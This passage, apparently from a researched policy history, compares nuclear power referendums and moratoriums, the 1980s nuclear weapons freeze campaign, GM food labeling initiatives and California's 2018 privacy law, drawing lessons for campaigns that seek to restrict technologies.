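Austria's parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978. Forum Politische Bildung's *Wendepunkte und Kontinuitäten* (1998) called the referendum the surprising end of the nuclear debate, but supporters of the Zwentendorf plant kept trying to reopen it. An attempt in parliament failed in 1985 because it lacked a two-thirds majority. The Chernobyl accident a year later ended these efforts, and in 1997 parliament voted unanimously to keep the country free of nuclear power. Austria had meanwhile built a coal and gas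 power station at nearby Dürnrohr that used the transmission lines meant for Zwentendorf.

### Sweden's three options

Thorbjörn Fälldin, leader of Sweden's Centre Party, became prime minister in 1976 after promising to end nuclear power. His coalition partners disagreed, and he let another reactor start. The government fell over the issue in 1978. In March 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island persuaded the Social Democrats, who supported nuclear power, to accept a referendum.

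The vote took place on March 23, 1980, and offered three options. All three included an eventual phase-out of nuclear power, so voters who wanted to keep it permanently had no option to support.

| Option | What it promised | Main supporters | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use up to 12 reactors, then phase them out as jobs and welfare allowed | Conservatives | 18.9% |
| 2 | The same, with public ownership of large new power plants and more energy saving | Social Democrats and Liberals | 39.1% |
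| 3 | Build no more, and close the six operating reactors within ten years | Centre Party and Communists | 38.7% |

The remaining voters, about 3%, cast blank ballots. Every option promised an end to nuclear power, and Parliament treated the result as a mandate for a slow phase-out, with 2010 as the end date. But Options 1 and 2, which together won 58% of the vote, allowed the industry to finish the reactors under construction. Sweden therefore doubled its operating reactors from six to twelve in the five years after the referendum.

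The Swedish state forced two reactors at Barsebäck to close, in 1999 and 2005. In 2009 the governing parties agreed to let companies replace old reactors, and parliament changed the law in 2010. Owners closed four more reactors between 2015 and 2020, mainly because they were losing money. The remaining six supply about 30% of Sweden's electricity. Later parliaments found the phase-out easy to abandon because the 1980 referendum was advisory and the end date was 30 years away.

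### Switzerland's repeated votes

Swiss citizens can propose constitutional amendments by collecting signatures, and opponents of nuclear power have done so repeatedly. The 2017 vote below was instead on a law that parliament had already passed.

| Year | Proposal | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Give nearby residents a vote on new plants | 48.8% |
| 1984 | Build no further plants | 45.0% |
| 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | 47.1% |
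| 1990 | Approve no new plants for ten years | 54.5% |
| 2003 | Extend the moratorium | 41.6% |
| 2003 | Phase out nuclear power | 33.7% |
| 2016 | Close existing plants on a fixed schedule | 45.8% |
| 2017 | Energy law banning new plants | 58.2% |

On September 23, 1990, voters accepted the moratorium and rejected the phase-out. About one voter in 13 must have been willing to pause construction but not to close working plants. The Chernobyl accident four years earlier probably helped the moratorium pass, since in 1984 voters had rejected a proposal to build no more plants.

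The moratorium had little to block, because parliament had already abandoned the reactor planned at Kaiseraugst, near Basel, in the late 1980s, after protesters occupied the site in 1975. When the moratorium expired in 2000, voters refused to extend it, and in 2008 power companies applied to build three new plants. The government suspended those applications within days of the Fukushima accident. The fixed end date made the moratorium easier to pass, but the movement then had to win again ten years later, when Chernobyl was less fresh in people's minds. California's moratorium lasts until a waste-disposal method exists, so its supporters have never needed another majority to keep it.

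### How Sacramento closed a working reactor

Rancho Seco, southeast of Sacramento, opened in 1975 and ran at less than 40% of its capacity over its lifetime. It belonged to the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a public utility with an elected board, so SMUD's customers could vote on the reactor's future. After a serious malfunction in December 1985, the reactor stayed shut for more than two years, and SMUD raised its rates sharply to pay for repairs and replacement power.

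In June 1988 Sacramento voters narrowly decided to give the Rancho Seco nuclear plant a trial period. On June 6, 1989, they voted on whether its owner, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), should keep operating it, and 53.4% said no. SMUD closed the reactor that month, although the vote was not legally binding.

The same area had been much friendlier to the industry in 1976, when Sacramento County voted 60% to 40% against Proposition 15, according to *Voter attitudes on the 1976 California nuclear initiative*. Between the two votes, an accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor from the same manufacturer as Rancho Seco's, and Rancho Seco went through years of breakdowns while bills rose. Many people could have voted to close the plant on cost alone. SMUD replaced it with power bought from other utilities, energy-saving programs and, later, gas-fired plants.

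### The German Greens

In West Germany, the movement began with farmers and winegrowers at Wyhl, a village near the French border. In February 1975 they and students from nearby Freiburg occupied the site of a planned reactor. A court halted construction, and the state eventually gave up the project. Protests spread to other sites, but all the parties in the federal parliament supported nuclear power, and the country had no national ballot initiatives. Activists therefore founded their own party, the Greens, in 1980.

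Germany elects its parliament by proportional representation, but a party normally needs at least 5% of the vote to win seats. The Greens won 1.5% in 1980 and 5.6% in 1983, when they entered parliament, helped by protests against new nuclear missiles. They became a lasting threat to the Social Democrats, who risked losing left-wing voters to them if they kept supporting reactors. In August 1986, four months after Chernobyl, the Social Democrats called for an end to nuclear power within ten years.

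The Greens first shared national power in 1998, 15 years after entering parliament. They won only 6.7% of the vote that year, but the Social Democrats needed them for a majority, and the coalition agreement included a nuclear phase-out. Jürgen Trittin, a Green, became environment minister. In June 2000 the government and the utilities agreed to limit each reactor to about 32 years of operation, and in 2002 parliament put the limits into law and banned new plants. Many activists had wanted immediate closure. The utilities accepted the deal partly because it let them run their reactors for years without further political interference.

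The law stayed in force when the Greens left government in 2005, but the balance between the other parties later changed, and in 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and pro-business Free Democrats extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Within days of the start of the Fukushima accident on March 11, 2011, Merkel ordered a three-month shutdown of the seven oldest reactors. An eighth was already offline. On March 27 the Greens won 24.2% in a state election in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed since 1953, and went on to lead a state government for the first time. In June, the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the last nine reactors by the end of 2022.

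Germany's last three reactors closed on April 15, 2023. A government that included the Greens had kept them open for a few extra months because Russia had cut gas supplies to Europe. Reversing policy twice also cost the state about 2.4 billion euros, which it agreed in 2021 to pay the utilities as compensation for the accelerated closure. The conservative-led coalition that took office in 2025 did not commit to reopening any of the plants.

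### How much the votes mattered

American utilities lost interest in reactors before most of these votes. They later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, including those in states with no restrictions. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis to 2% to 3% afterwards, so utilities needed fewer plants. High interest rates and longer construction times also made each plant more expensive. No company began building another reactor in the United States until 2013. Moratoriums passed in the 1980s therefore prohibited reactors that no company was planning to build.

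California's law seems to have mattered more in its early years. In the utilities' lawsuit, a federal trial court found that the restrictions made further investment in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk," and that the companies would revive their plans if the restrictions were removed. The utilities had reason to exaggerate, because they had to show that the law was harming them. Still, the state did stop Sundesert, a real project that had funding.

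Opponents also helped to raise costs, so cost is not a fully separate explanation. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compares France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. All four went through the oil crisis and slower growth in demand, but their nuclear programs developed very differently. In the United States and West Germany, opponents could delay plants through courts and licensing hearings, and the delays added to the cost. In France, where a state-owned utility built the reactors and the licensing process gave opponents few openings, large protests barely slowed construction. Four countries are too few to measure each cause, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that economics alone stopped the reactors.

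Accidents had the clearest effect on timing. Italy held its referendum in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl. Its three questions were about the government's power to choose sites, payments to towns that accepted plants, and the state utility's part in foreign projects. None directly proposed closing a reactor, but between 72% and 81% voted against the industry on each. Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. In 2011, three months after Fukushima, about 94% voted against a plan to build new reactors.

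Fukushima had different effects elsewhere. *How Natural Disasters Can Affect Environmental Concerns, Risk Aversion, and Even Politics* (Goebel, Krekel et al., 2015) compared surveys from before and after the accident in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Support for the Greens rose significantly across Germany, but in the other two countries it rose only among people living near reactors. British governments continued to plan new plants. At the time of the accident, Germany had a large Green party, a phase-out law that it had weakened months earlier, and an important state election two weeks away. Merkel, a physicist by training, said the accident had changed her view of the risk, and she may have meant it. Fear of losing votes would have led to the same decision, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which mattered more.

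The evidence that a vote closed a reactor is strongest for Austria and Sacramento. In both places the reactor was already built and its owner wanted to run it, but the vote kept it from running. Sweden's referendum and Switzerland's moratorium changed much less.

### What replaced the reactors, and which bans have gone

Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power in 1990 and none after April 2023. Renewables supplied 59.4% in 2024, and since 2010 their output has grown by more than nuclear output has fallen. Coal use has also fallen, but it would have fallen faster if the reactors had stayed open. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates how other power plants would have operated without the 2011 closures. It finds that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, at a cost to society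 of 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mainly because air pollution from coal shortened people's lives.

Climate concerns have led some former opponents to support nuclear power, and higher electricity prices have added to the pressure to allow it. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 under a government that included Green parties, and its parliament repealed the law in May 2025. Italy's cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow reactors again. The Swiss government asked parliament the same year to lift the ban that voters had approved in 2017, though opponents could force another referendum. In Taiwan, 74% of those who voted in August 2025 favored restarting a reactor that had closed three months earlier, but the proposal failed because turnout was too low.

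Five American states lifted their prohibitions on new reactors over the past decade, and 11 still restricted them in March 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). New Jersey changed its law later that spring. Its governor, Mikie Sherrill, presented the repeal as a way to lower energy prices, which had risen nearly 78% since 2016, according to Fox 5 NY's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants*. The electricity demand of AI data centers has strengthened the case for repealing the anti-nuclear movement's restrictions.

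California has kept its moratorium for 50 years. In February 2026 Lisa Calderon, a Democratic member of the state assembly, introduced a bill, AB 2647, to exempt newer reactor designs. By May, legislators had replaced the exemption with a study (ExchangeMonitor, *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom announced in September that he had signed this version, which orders an assessment of whether new plants could help the state reach its 2045 goal of carbon-free electricity (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry*, 2026). Repeal might not have led to any construction. Ralph Cavanagh, an environmentalist who helped negotiate the planned closure of the state's last nuclear plant, told Insurance Journal that no California utility had shown any interest in building more.

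That last plant, Diablo Canyon, is still running. PG&E agreed in 2016 to close it, but Newsom delayed the closure in 2022 after heat waves caused blackouts. His successor will decide whether it operates beyond 2030. Patteson (2026) reported in *Becerra avoids backing nuclear energy in bid to govern power-starved California* that Xavier Becerra, a candidate for governor, had avoided endorsing nuclear power.

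## The nuclear weapons freeze campaign, 1980 to 1984

Reactor opponents could ask their own governments to stop, whatever other countries did. Opponents of the nuclear arms race had a harder case to make, because an American halt might have left the Soviet Union ahead. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign therefore asked both countries to stop at the same time. Campaigners for an international AI slowdown now make a similar request of the United States and China. The freeze campaign won votes across the country, but Congress never enacted the freeze.

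### A halt for both sides

Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher in Massachusetts, proposed the freeze. Several peace groups already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In December 1979, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they instead asked for a halt by both the United States and the Soviet Union. She and three peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980.

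According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, Forsberg wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, testing and assembling warheads, and testing, producing and deploying the missiles that carry them. They could maintain and replace existing weapons but not modernize them. Negotiated reductions would come later.

A mutual halt was easier for legislators to defend than a unilateral one, which they would have had to justify whenever the Soviet Union built more missiles. A mutual halt would preserve the existing balance, and the United States would lose nothing by proposing it if the Soviets refused. Opponents therefore had to argue that the balance was already dangerous or that the Soviets would cheat.

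President Reagan made the first argument, saying that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority." *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress (Lowenthal and Freedman 1982), found no definitive answer on which side was ahead. The Soviets had more launchers and missiles that could carry more weight, while the Americans had more warheads and their land-based missiles were more accurate.

The second argument was stronger. A halt to everything made a simple slogan, but a treaty requiring it would have been difficult to verify. Each country could count the other's deployed missiles and observe its test flights, but production was much harder to monitor, and the Soviet Union had often resisted inspections on its territory. Earlier treaties had limited launchers partly because they were easy to count.

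Reagan also endorsed a rival proposal, from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, for a freeze after both countries had cut their forces to equal levels. Senators who supported it could say they favored a freeze, even as the United States went on building new weapons.

### Town meetings, a march and the ballot

Forsberg and a fellow activist planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups and the wider public, and to enter electoral politics last. But local activists put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts as early as November 1980, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan the same day, according to historian Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

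The freeze campaign's organizers put their headquarters in St. Louis, rather than on the East Coast, to appeal to the political mainstream. Reagan's arms buildup, and his officials' talk of fighting and surviving a nuclear war, brought the campaign many more supporters. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, in what was then the largest political rally in American history.

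Wisconsin voters approved a freeze measure in September 1982, and nine more states voted on November 2. Only Arizona rejected it. The measure won 66.0% in New Jersey, according to Ballotpedia, and 58.7% in Rhode Island. It won 61.5% in Oregon (Matassa, 1982, *Oregon awaits the freeze*) but only 52.3% in California, Reagan's home state. Counts of the local votes differ. Wittner counted votes that year in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the US electorate, with defeats in one state and three localities.

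None of these measures restricted weapons. Oregon's and California's required the governor to send similar letters, Oregon's to Reagan, and those in New Jersey and Rhode Island were advisory. Voters could approve them without giving anything up, whereas California's 1976 reactor initiative had threatened plants that supplied electricity. A 60% vote for a letter is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than the same vote for a binding law would be.

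The government was the campaign's main opponent. Robert McFarlane, a White House national security official, led a group that sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said the FBI had found no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated it.

### What the House passed

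Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and two House members introduced the same text in their chamber. That August the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a similar resolution with one that put arms reductions first. Democrats then gained 26 House seats in the November elections. Freeze supporters credited their movement with a net gain of 20 to 30 seats, but unemployment was above 10%, which would have hurt the president's party anyway.

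The new House debated the freeze for 42 hours over six days, according to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. Supporters defeated several hostile amendments but lost 221 to 203 on one from Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat. His amendment required arms reductions to follow the freeze within a reasonable period, which the negotiators would specify. Both sides took this to mean that the freeze would otherwise end, NZPA-Reuter reported in *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

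Under the original plan, both arsenals would have stayed frozen if later talks failed. The amendment let both countries start building again in that case, so a government that disliked the freeze could escape it by refusing to agree on reductions. Other clauses let the United States continue to modernize and deploy weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement, according to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*.

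The House passed the resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149. The Republican leader, Bob Michel, said "the pure 'freeze' has lost." Reagan still opposed the resolution but called the Levitas amendment "especially welcome" in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983). The resolution was nonbinding, and the Senate was unlikely to pass it.

Later that month the House still supported the recommendations of a presidential commission, which included deploying the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have banned. In July it voted 220 to 207 against removing MX purchases from the defense bill, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 248*. Even allowing for absences, at least 60 of the 278 members who had voted for the freeze must have voted to keep the purchases. Voting for the resolution had let them satisfy freeze supporters without giving up a weapon.

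Congress withheld production money for the MX missile in December 1982 and in 1985 limited deployment to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted. The freeze campaign may have helped, but many members also doubted that the military had found a safe place to base the missile. For that reason, Lowenthal and Freedman noted, a Senate subcommittee had voted 9 to 0 against funding it in March 1982.

On October 31, 1983, the Senate rejected Kennedy's freeze proposal by 58 to 40. Its supporters had expected to lose but wanted every senator's position on record before the election year. In December the campaign instead asked Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests and new missiles for as long as the Soviet Union also stopped. The cutoff would have had the force of law. The campaign lost supporters in Congress because, as the National Academies explained, members could no longer back the freeze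 and still vote for the MX missile.

### Freeze Voter and the 1984 election

In 1983 supporters founded Freeze Voter '84, a political action committee, to elect a president and a Congress that would enact the freeze. It started with no budget, office or staff. By the 1984 election it had raised nearly $3.5 million and had 20,000 volunteers and 40 affiliated committees in 32 states, according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Freeze Voter Records*. Volunteers went door to door and phoned people to find supporters of the freeze, then urged them to vote for the candidates Freeze Voter had endorsed.

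Freeze Voter's candidates won four of the eight Senate races and 25 of the 35 House races it targeted. Several of the House winners, such as Gerry Studds of Massachusetts and Marcy Kaptur of Ohio, were incumbents, who usually win, so the totals are weak evidence of how many votes the group changed. The Senate victories of Paul Simon in Illinois and Tom Harkin in Iowa are better evidence, because both defeated Republican incumbents in states that Reagan carried. But other issues also mattered in those races, including a farm crisis in Iowa.

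Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, supported the freeze. His party's platform promised to stop testing nuclear weapons, and to stop testing and deploying new strategic missiles, during negotiations if the Soviets did the same. Reagan won 49 states and 59% of the vote. Support for the freeze had averaged 72% in five polls in 1983. If voters in 1984 held the same views, at least 31% of them favored the freeze and voted for Reagan, which would be more than half of his supporters.

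The economy is the simplest explanation. The Texas Observer (1986) noted that personal incomes rose sharply in the second quarter of 1984. Many people who favored the freeze seem to have cared more about the recovery.

Reagan had also made the choice on nuclear weapons less clear. In April 1982 he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on missile defense. Maar argues that the program let the White House take the campaign's momentum. He also blames politicians who used the freeze to win votes and then weakened it. By the fall of 1984, when Reagan met the Soviet foreign minister at the White House, voters who feared nuclear war no longer had to see him as the more dangerous choice.

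Support for the freeze also fell sharply in 1982 polls when the question supposed that the Soviets could cheat or would end up ahead. Many of the people who cared most about the freeze probably already voted Democratic, so they had no votes to take away from Reagan. Freeze Voter needed people who would otherwise have voted for him, but it had only about 18 months to find them, and press coverage of the issue fell after 1983.

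### The dispute over Reagan's change of course

Reagan never negotiated a freeze, and his 1984 landslide suggests that opposing one did him little harm. In November 1983, NATO began deploying new American missiles in Western Europe despite huge protests. The historians Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson attribute Reagan's later arms agreements to his long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar criticizes their books for neglecting domestic politics.

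White House records show that officials took the campaign seriously. Maar found an April 1982 memo in which the national security adviser, William Clark, said the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge." Another aide warned that the issue could crowd out almost every public concern except jobs. McFarlane later told Wittner he had seen the campaign as a threat to congressional support for new weapons and possibly to Reagan's reelection.

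These documents are good evidence that the campaign changed what Reagan said, but weaker evidence that it changed what he wanted. One aide, James Cicconi, recommended using the language of the freeze to "win the propaganda battle," so the softer tone was partly a way to defeat the campaign. But Reagan also spoke this way in private. In the fall of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Political pressure seems to have given him a reason to act on an idea he already liked.

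The timing of the arms talks is mixed evidence that the freeze campaign influenced Reagan. He proposed talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, two months after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, and domestic pressure may well have hurried him. But he had offered to eliminate intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, before the freeze was a national issue. European opinion is a better explanation for that offer. According to the History News Network, Reagan recalled that his first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted early talks partly because of public feeling in West Germany and other European countries.

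The Soviets walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, when the new American missiles arrived. Negotiations resumed in March 1985, after Reagan had won his last election and the freeze campaign had lost much of its strength. In December 1987 he signed a treaty that required both countries to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Because he could not run again, he cannot have signed it for fear of losing votes himself, although he may still have cared about his party and his reputation.

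Soviet politics offers a simpler explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, when the economy was weak and the military was very expensive. He accepted terms that earlier leaders had refused, including destroying about 1,850 Soviet missiles in exchange for about 850 American ones. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that economic decline pushed Soviet leaders to retreat from the rivalry.

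Wittner replies that the peace movement influenced Gorbachev too. Gorbachev met its leaders often and said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations. He had reason to flatter Western audiences, but the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), also found that Western scientists had helped persuade him to suspend nuclear tests. If so, part of the movement's success came from persuading a foreign leader rather than from threatening American legislators with electoral defeat.

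Some critics believe a freeze would have prevented the 1987 treaty. Warrior Maven's *China's Nuclear Weapons Explosion* argues that it would have kept Soviet missiles in place while blocking the American missiles deployed in response. The United States would have had less to trade in negotiations. The freeze's sponsors, however, wanted reductions to follow it.

Congress eventually made one part of the freeze binding. In 1992 Hatfield and two Democratic senators, James Exon and George Mitchell, won a nine-month halt to American nuclear tests and strict limits on later ones. President George H. W. Bush disliked the provision but signed it because it was part of a spending bill that also funded a particle collider in Texas. The United States then went more than 30 years without an explosive nuclear test. The missile treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia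 of violating it. The Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025) again asked the nuclear powers for a "mutual and verifiable halt."

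## Ballot initiatives on genetically modified food and online privacy

Most of the freeze measures of 1982 asked officials to send letters or state an opinion. Later initiatives on labeling genetically modified food and on online privacy proposed binding laws that would cost large companies money. Food and seed companies spent heavily and defeated every statewide labeling initiative. In 2018, technology companies facing a California privacy initiative accepted a law from the state legislature instead of fighting the initiative at the polls.

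### Three narrow defeats on food labels

Genetically modified (GM) crops have DNA altered in a laboratory, usually so that the plants survive weedkiller or resist insects. By 2012 they made up about 90% of American corn and soybeans, so most processed food contained GM ingredients. Federal law did not require labels to disclose them.

California's Proposition 37 (2012) would have required labels on most genetically modified food in shops and stopped companies from calling it "natural." Washington's Initiative 522 (2013) and Oregon's Measure 92 (2014) also proposed mandatory labels. All three were far ahead in September polls but lost in November.

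| Measure | September poll, for and against | October poll, for and against | Final vote in favor | Supporters spent | Opponents spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2012 | 61% to 25% | 44% to 42% | 48.6% | About $9 million | About $46 million |
| Washington, 2013 | 66% to 21% | 46% to 42% | 48.9% | About $8 million | About $22 million |
| Oregon, 2014 | 53% to 21% | 44% to 43% | 49.97% | About $8 million | About $21 million |

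Oregon's 2014 labeling measure failed by 837 votes out of 1.5 million, after a recount. Voters had rejected a similar measure in 2002 by 70% to 30%, so support for labeling had risen by about 20 percentage points in 12 years.

Most of the opposing money came from food manufacturers and companies that sell GM seed, such as Monsanto and DuPont. Food brands had more to fear from angry shoppers than seed companies did. In Washington, the Grocery Manufacturers Association collected money from PepsiCo, Nestlé, Coca-Cola and other members, then gave $11 million to the opposition under its own name. The state attorney general sued the association for hiding the donors. A judge fined it $18 million in 2016, three years after the vote.

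### How the leads disappeared

Opponents mostly attacked the details of labeling rather than the idea itself. In California advertisements, they warned that Proposition 37 would add up to $400 a year to a family's grocery bill, a figure from a study that the opposition had paid for. They also mocked the exemptions, under which soy milk from GM soybeans would need a label but milk from cows that ate GM feed would not. Because private citizens could sue over missing labels, opponents said lawyers would benefit most.

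These arguments gave people who liked labels a reason to vote against this particular law. Most of California's large newspapers opposed it too, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science said labels would mislead consumers about food that was safe.

Initiatives also start at a disadvantage. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reported that only 35% of the 401 initiatives on the California ballot since 1911 have passed. Voters tend to vote no when they are unsure. An opposition campaign can therefore defeat a labeling measure by raising doubts about it, without convincing voters that labels are bad.

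In Oregon, 26% of voters were undecided in September. By election day the yes side had lost only three points while the no side had gained 29, so nearly all the movement could have come from undecided voters. In California and Washington, fewer voters were undecided and the yes side lost 12 and 17 points respectively, so some early supporters must have changed their minds, unless the September polls overstated support or supporters were less likely to vote.

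Money clearly mattered, but it is hard to say how much. Colorado and Oregon voted on labeling measures on the same day. In Colorado, supporters raised about $1 million, against more than $16 million for the opposition, and lost by almost two to one. In Oregon, supporters had $8 million, which was enough to advertise across the state, and they nearly won despite being outspent by more than two to one. But Oregon is also more liberal and has many organic farms, so its voters might have been friendlier to labels regardless of spending.

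### Vermont's law and the federal one that replaced it

Vermont has no statewide initiative, so campaigners there had to persuade legislators. In April 2014 the state House passed a labeling bill 114 to 30, after the Senate had approved it 28 to 2. Connecticut and Maine had already passed labeling laws, but these would take effect only if enough nearby states did the same. Vermont's law had no such condition and would apply from July 1, 2016. The Grocery Manufacturers Association sued, but a judge refused to suspend the law.

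Vermont has fewer than 650,000 people, but food companies did not want to print separate packages for it. In early 2016, Campbell Soup, General Mills and several others announced that they would label GM products nationwide. The industry also asked Congress to preempt Vermont's law with voluntary labeling. The House had passed such a bill in 2015, but in March 2016 the Senate version got 48 votes, 12 short of the 60 needed to end debate.

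With the July deadline approaching, the industry needed Democratic votes. Senators Pat Roberts, a Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, agreed on a bill that made disclosure mandatory but much less visible. The Senate passed it 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117. President Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

| | Vermont's law | Federal law and the 2018 rule that put it into practice |
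|---|---|---|
| What shoppers see | The words "produced with genetic engineering" | The word "bioengineered," a symbol, or a code to scan with a phone |
| Sugar and oil from GM crops | Needed a label | Exempt if tests detect no modified genetic material |
| Accidental traces | Allowed up to 0.9% of the product's weight | Allowed up to 5% of each ingredient |
| Penalties | Up to $1,000 a day for each product | No fines, though the government can publish violations |
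| State labeling laws | | Forbidden |

Congress still required companies to disclose GM ingredients, but it dropped the plain wording, the fines, and states' right to set stricter rules. In October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Agriculture should not have exempted highly refined ingredients as a group, so the rule may eventually cover more food.

The federal standard still went further than the industry had wanted. Vermont's law had given companies a reason to seek one. The filibuster usually hurts movements that want new rules, but here it let labeling supporters block a purely voluntary standard.

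The labels have not reduced the amount of GM food that American farmers grow, and they may have made people more comfortable with it. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country and found that opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont after labels appeared. This suggests that movements may not be able to rely on disclosure to turn the public against a technology, although the evidence comes from one small state where the labels were in use only briefly.

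### Bans on growing GM crops

Some campaigns tried to restrict the growing of GM crops, not just require labels. In November 2014, voters in Maui County, Hawaii, narrowly approved a moratorium on growing them until the county had studied their safety. The opposing campaign spent nearly $8 million, more than had ever been spent on a local vote in the state, and most of it came from Monsanto and Dow, which grew seed in the county. The moratorium never took effect, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that federal and state law overrode it. Voters in Jackson County, Oregon, banned GM crops in May 2014 by about two to one, and that ban survived a legal challenge because the state legislature had specifically allowed it.

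In Switzerland, where voters could bind the whole country, two-thirds of them rejected a 1998 initiative to ban GM animals, the release of GM plants and patents on both. Drug companies and scientists had warned that it would damage medical research. Campaigners' next initiative was much narrower. It proposed a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops and did not restrict research or imports. The government recommended a no vote, but 55.7% of voters approved the moratorium on November 27, 2005, with majorities in every canton.

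Parliament has since extended the moratorium five times, most recently to the end of 2030, while the Swiss moratorium on nuclear power plants ended after ten years because voters refused to renew it. The GM moratorium has lasted partly because so few people lose anything by it. Power companies had wanted new reactors, but Swiss farmers did not grow GM crops commercially, and no large group of them was waiting to start. Their national union supported the ban, which let them market their products as GM-free. Syngenta, a seed company based in Basel, could go on selling GM seed abroad. In 2025 the government proposed a separate law that could allow some plants made with newer gene-editing methods.

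### Alastair Mactaggart's privacy initiative

Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer in San Francisco, became interested in privacy after a Google engineer told him at a party that people would be horrified by how much the company knew about them. He spent about $3 million of his own money on an initiative for the November 2018 ballot. In May 2018 his campaign submitted about 629,000 signatures, more than the roughly 366,000 it needed.

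The initiative would have let Californians find out what kinds of personal data a company had collected about them, tell it to stop selling the data, and sue it for violations. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to an opposing committee, and there were reports that the industry might spend $100 million. Facebook stopped funding the committee in April 2018, after news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

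Mactaggart offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature first passed a good enough law, but he could withdraw it only until June 28, when the state would finalize the ballot. Assembly member Ed Chau and Senator Robert Hertzberg turned an existing bill into the California Consumer Privacy Act within about a week. Both houses passed it unanimously on June 28, Governor Jerry Brown signed it, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative the same day. To protect both sides, the legislature had included a clause that the law would take effect only if he withdrew the initiative.

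The law kept the rights to see personal data and to stop its sale, and added a right to have the data deleted. In exchange, Mactaggart agreed that individuals could sue only over data breaches and that the attorney general would enforce everything else.

Technology companies disliked the law, but they disliked the initiative more. In California, only voters can amend an initiative unless its text waives that rule, according to Ballotpedia. Mactaggart's initiative would have let the legislature make changes, but only with 70% of the votes in each house. The legislature could amend the new law, an ordinary statute, by simple majority, and companies had 18 months to lobby for changes before it took effect in January 2020. The Internet Association, which represented large technology companies, called for corrections as soon as the law passed.

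### How the withdrawal bargain works

A 2014 California law lets sponsors withdraw an initiative even after collecting enough signatures to qualify it. Klaus and colleagues called this an "offramp" that gives sponsors a chance to compromise with the legislature. Before then, sponsors could not take a qualified measure off the ballot, so legislators had less to gain by making them an offer.

Suppose an initiative has an even chance of passing, would cost an industry $1 billion if it passed, and would cost the industry $100 million to fight. The industry's expected loss is $600 million (half of $1 billion, plus the campaign), so it should prefer any law that costs it less than that. The sponsor has an even chance of getting everything or nothing, so a law certain to deliver more than half of the initiative is better for it than a vote. Both sides therefore gain from a law that delivers between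 50% and 60% of the initiative.

If support falls and the initiative has only a 30% chance of passing, the range drops to between 30% and 40%. The sponsor's bargaining power depends on the odds of winning the vote, so sponsors do best to negotiate while their polls are high and before the opposition starts advertising. The labeling campaigns led by 32 to 45 points in September, but by late October a sponsor would have had much less bargaining power.

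If the industry expects to persuade legislators to amend the law after it passes and remove a quarter of its cost, it can accept a text that looks 80% as strong as the initiative, because it expects to bear only 60% of the initiative's cost. A sponsor who does not foresee the amendments will think the deal is better than it is.

The bargain requires a plausible chance of winning a majority and enough money to collect signatures. A campaign can strike it without single-issue voters, volunteers or a membership organization, and Mactaggart had almost none of these. It is therefore much faster than building a bloc of committed voters, but it leaves few people to defend the law afterwards.

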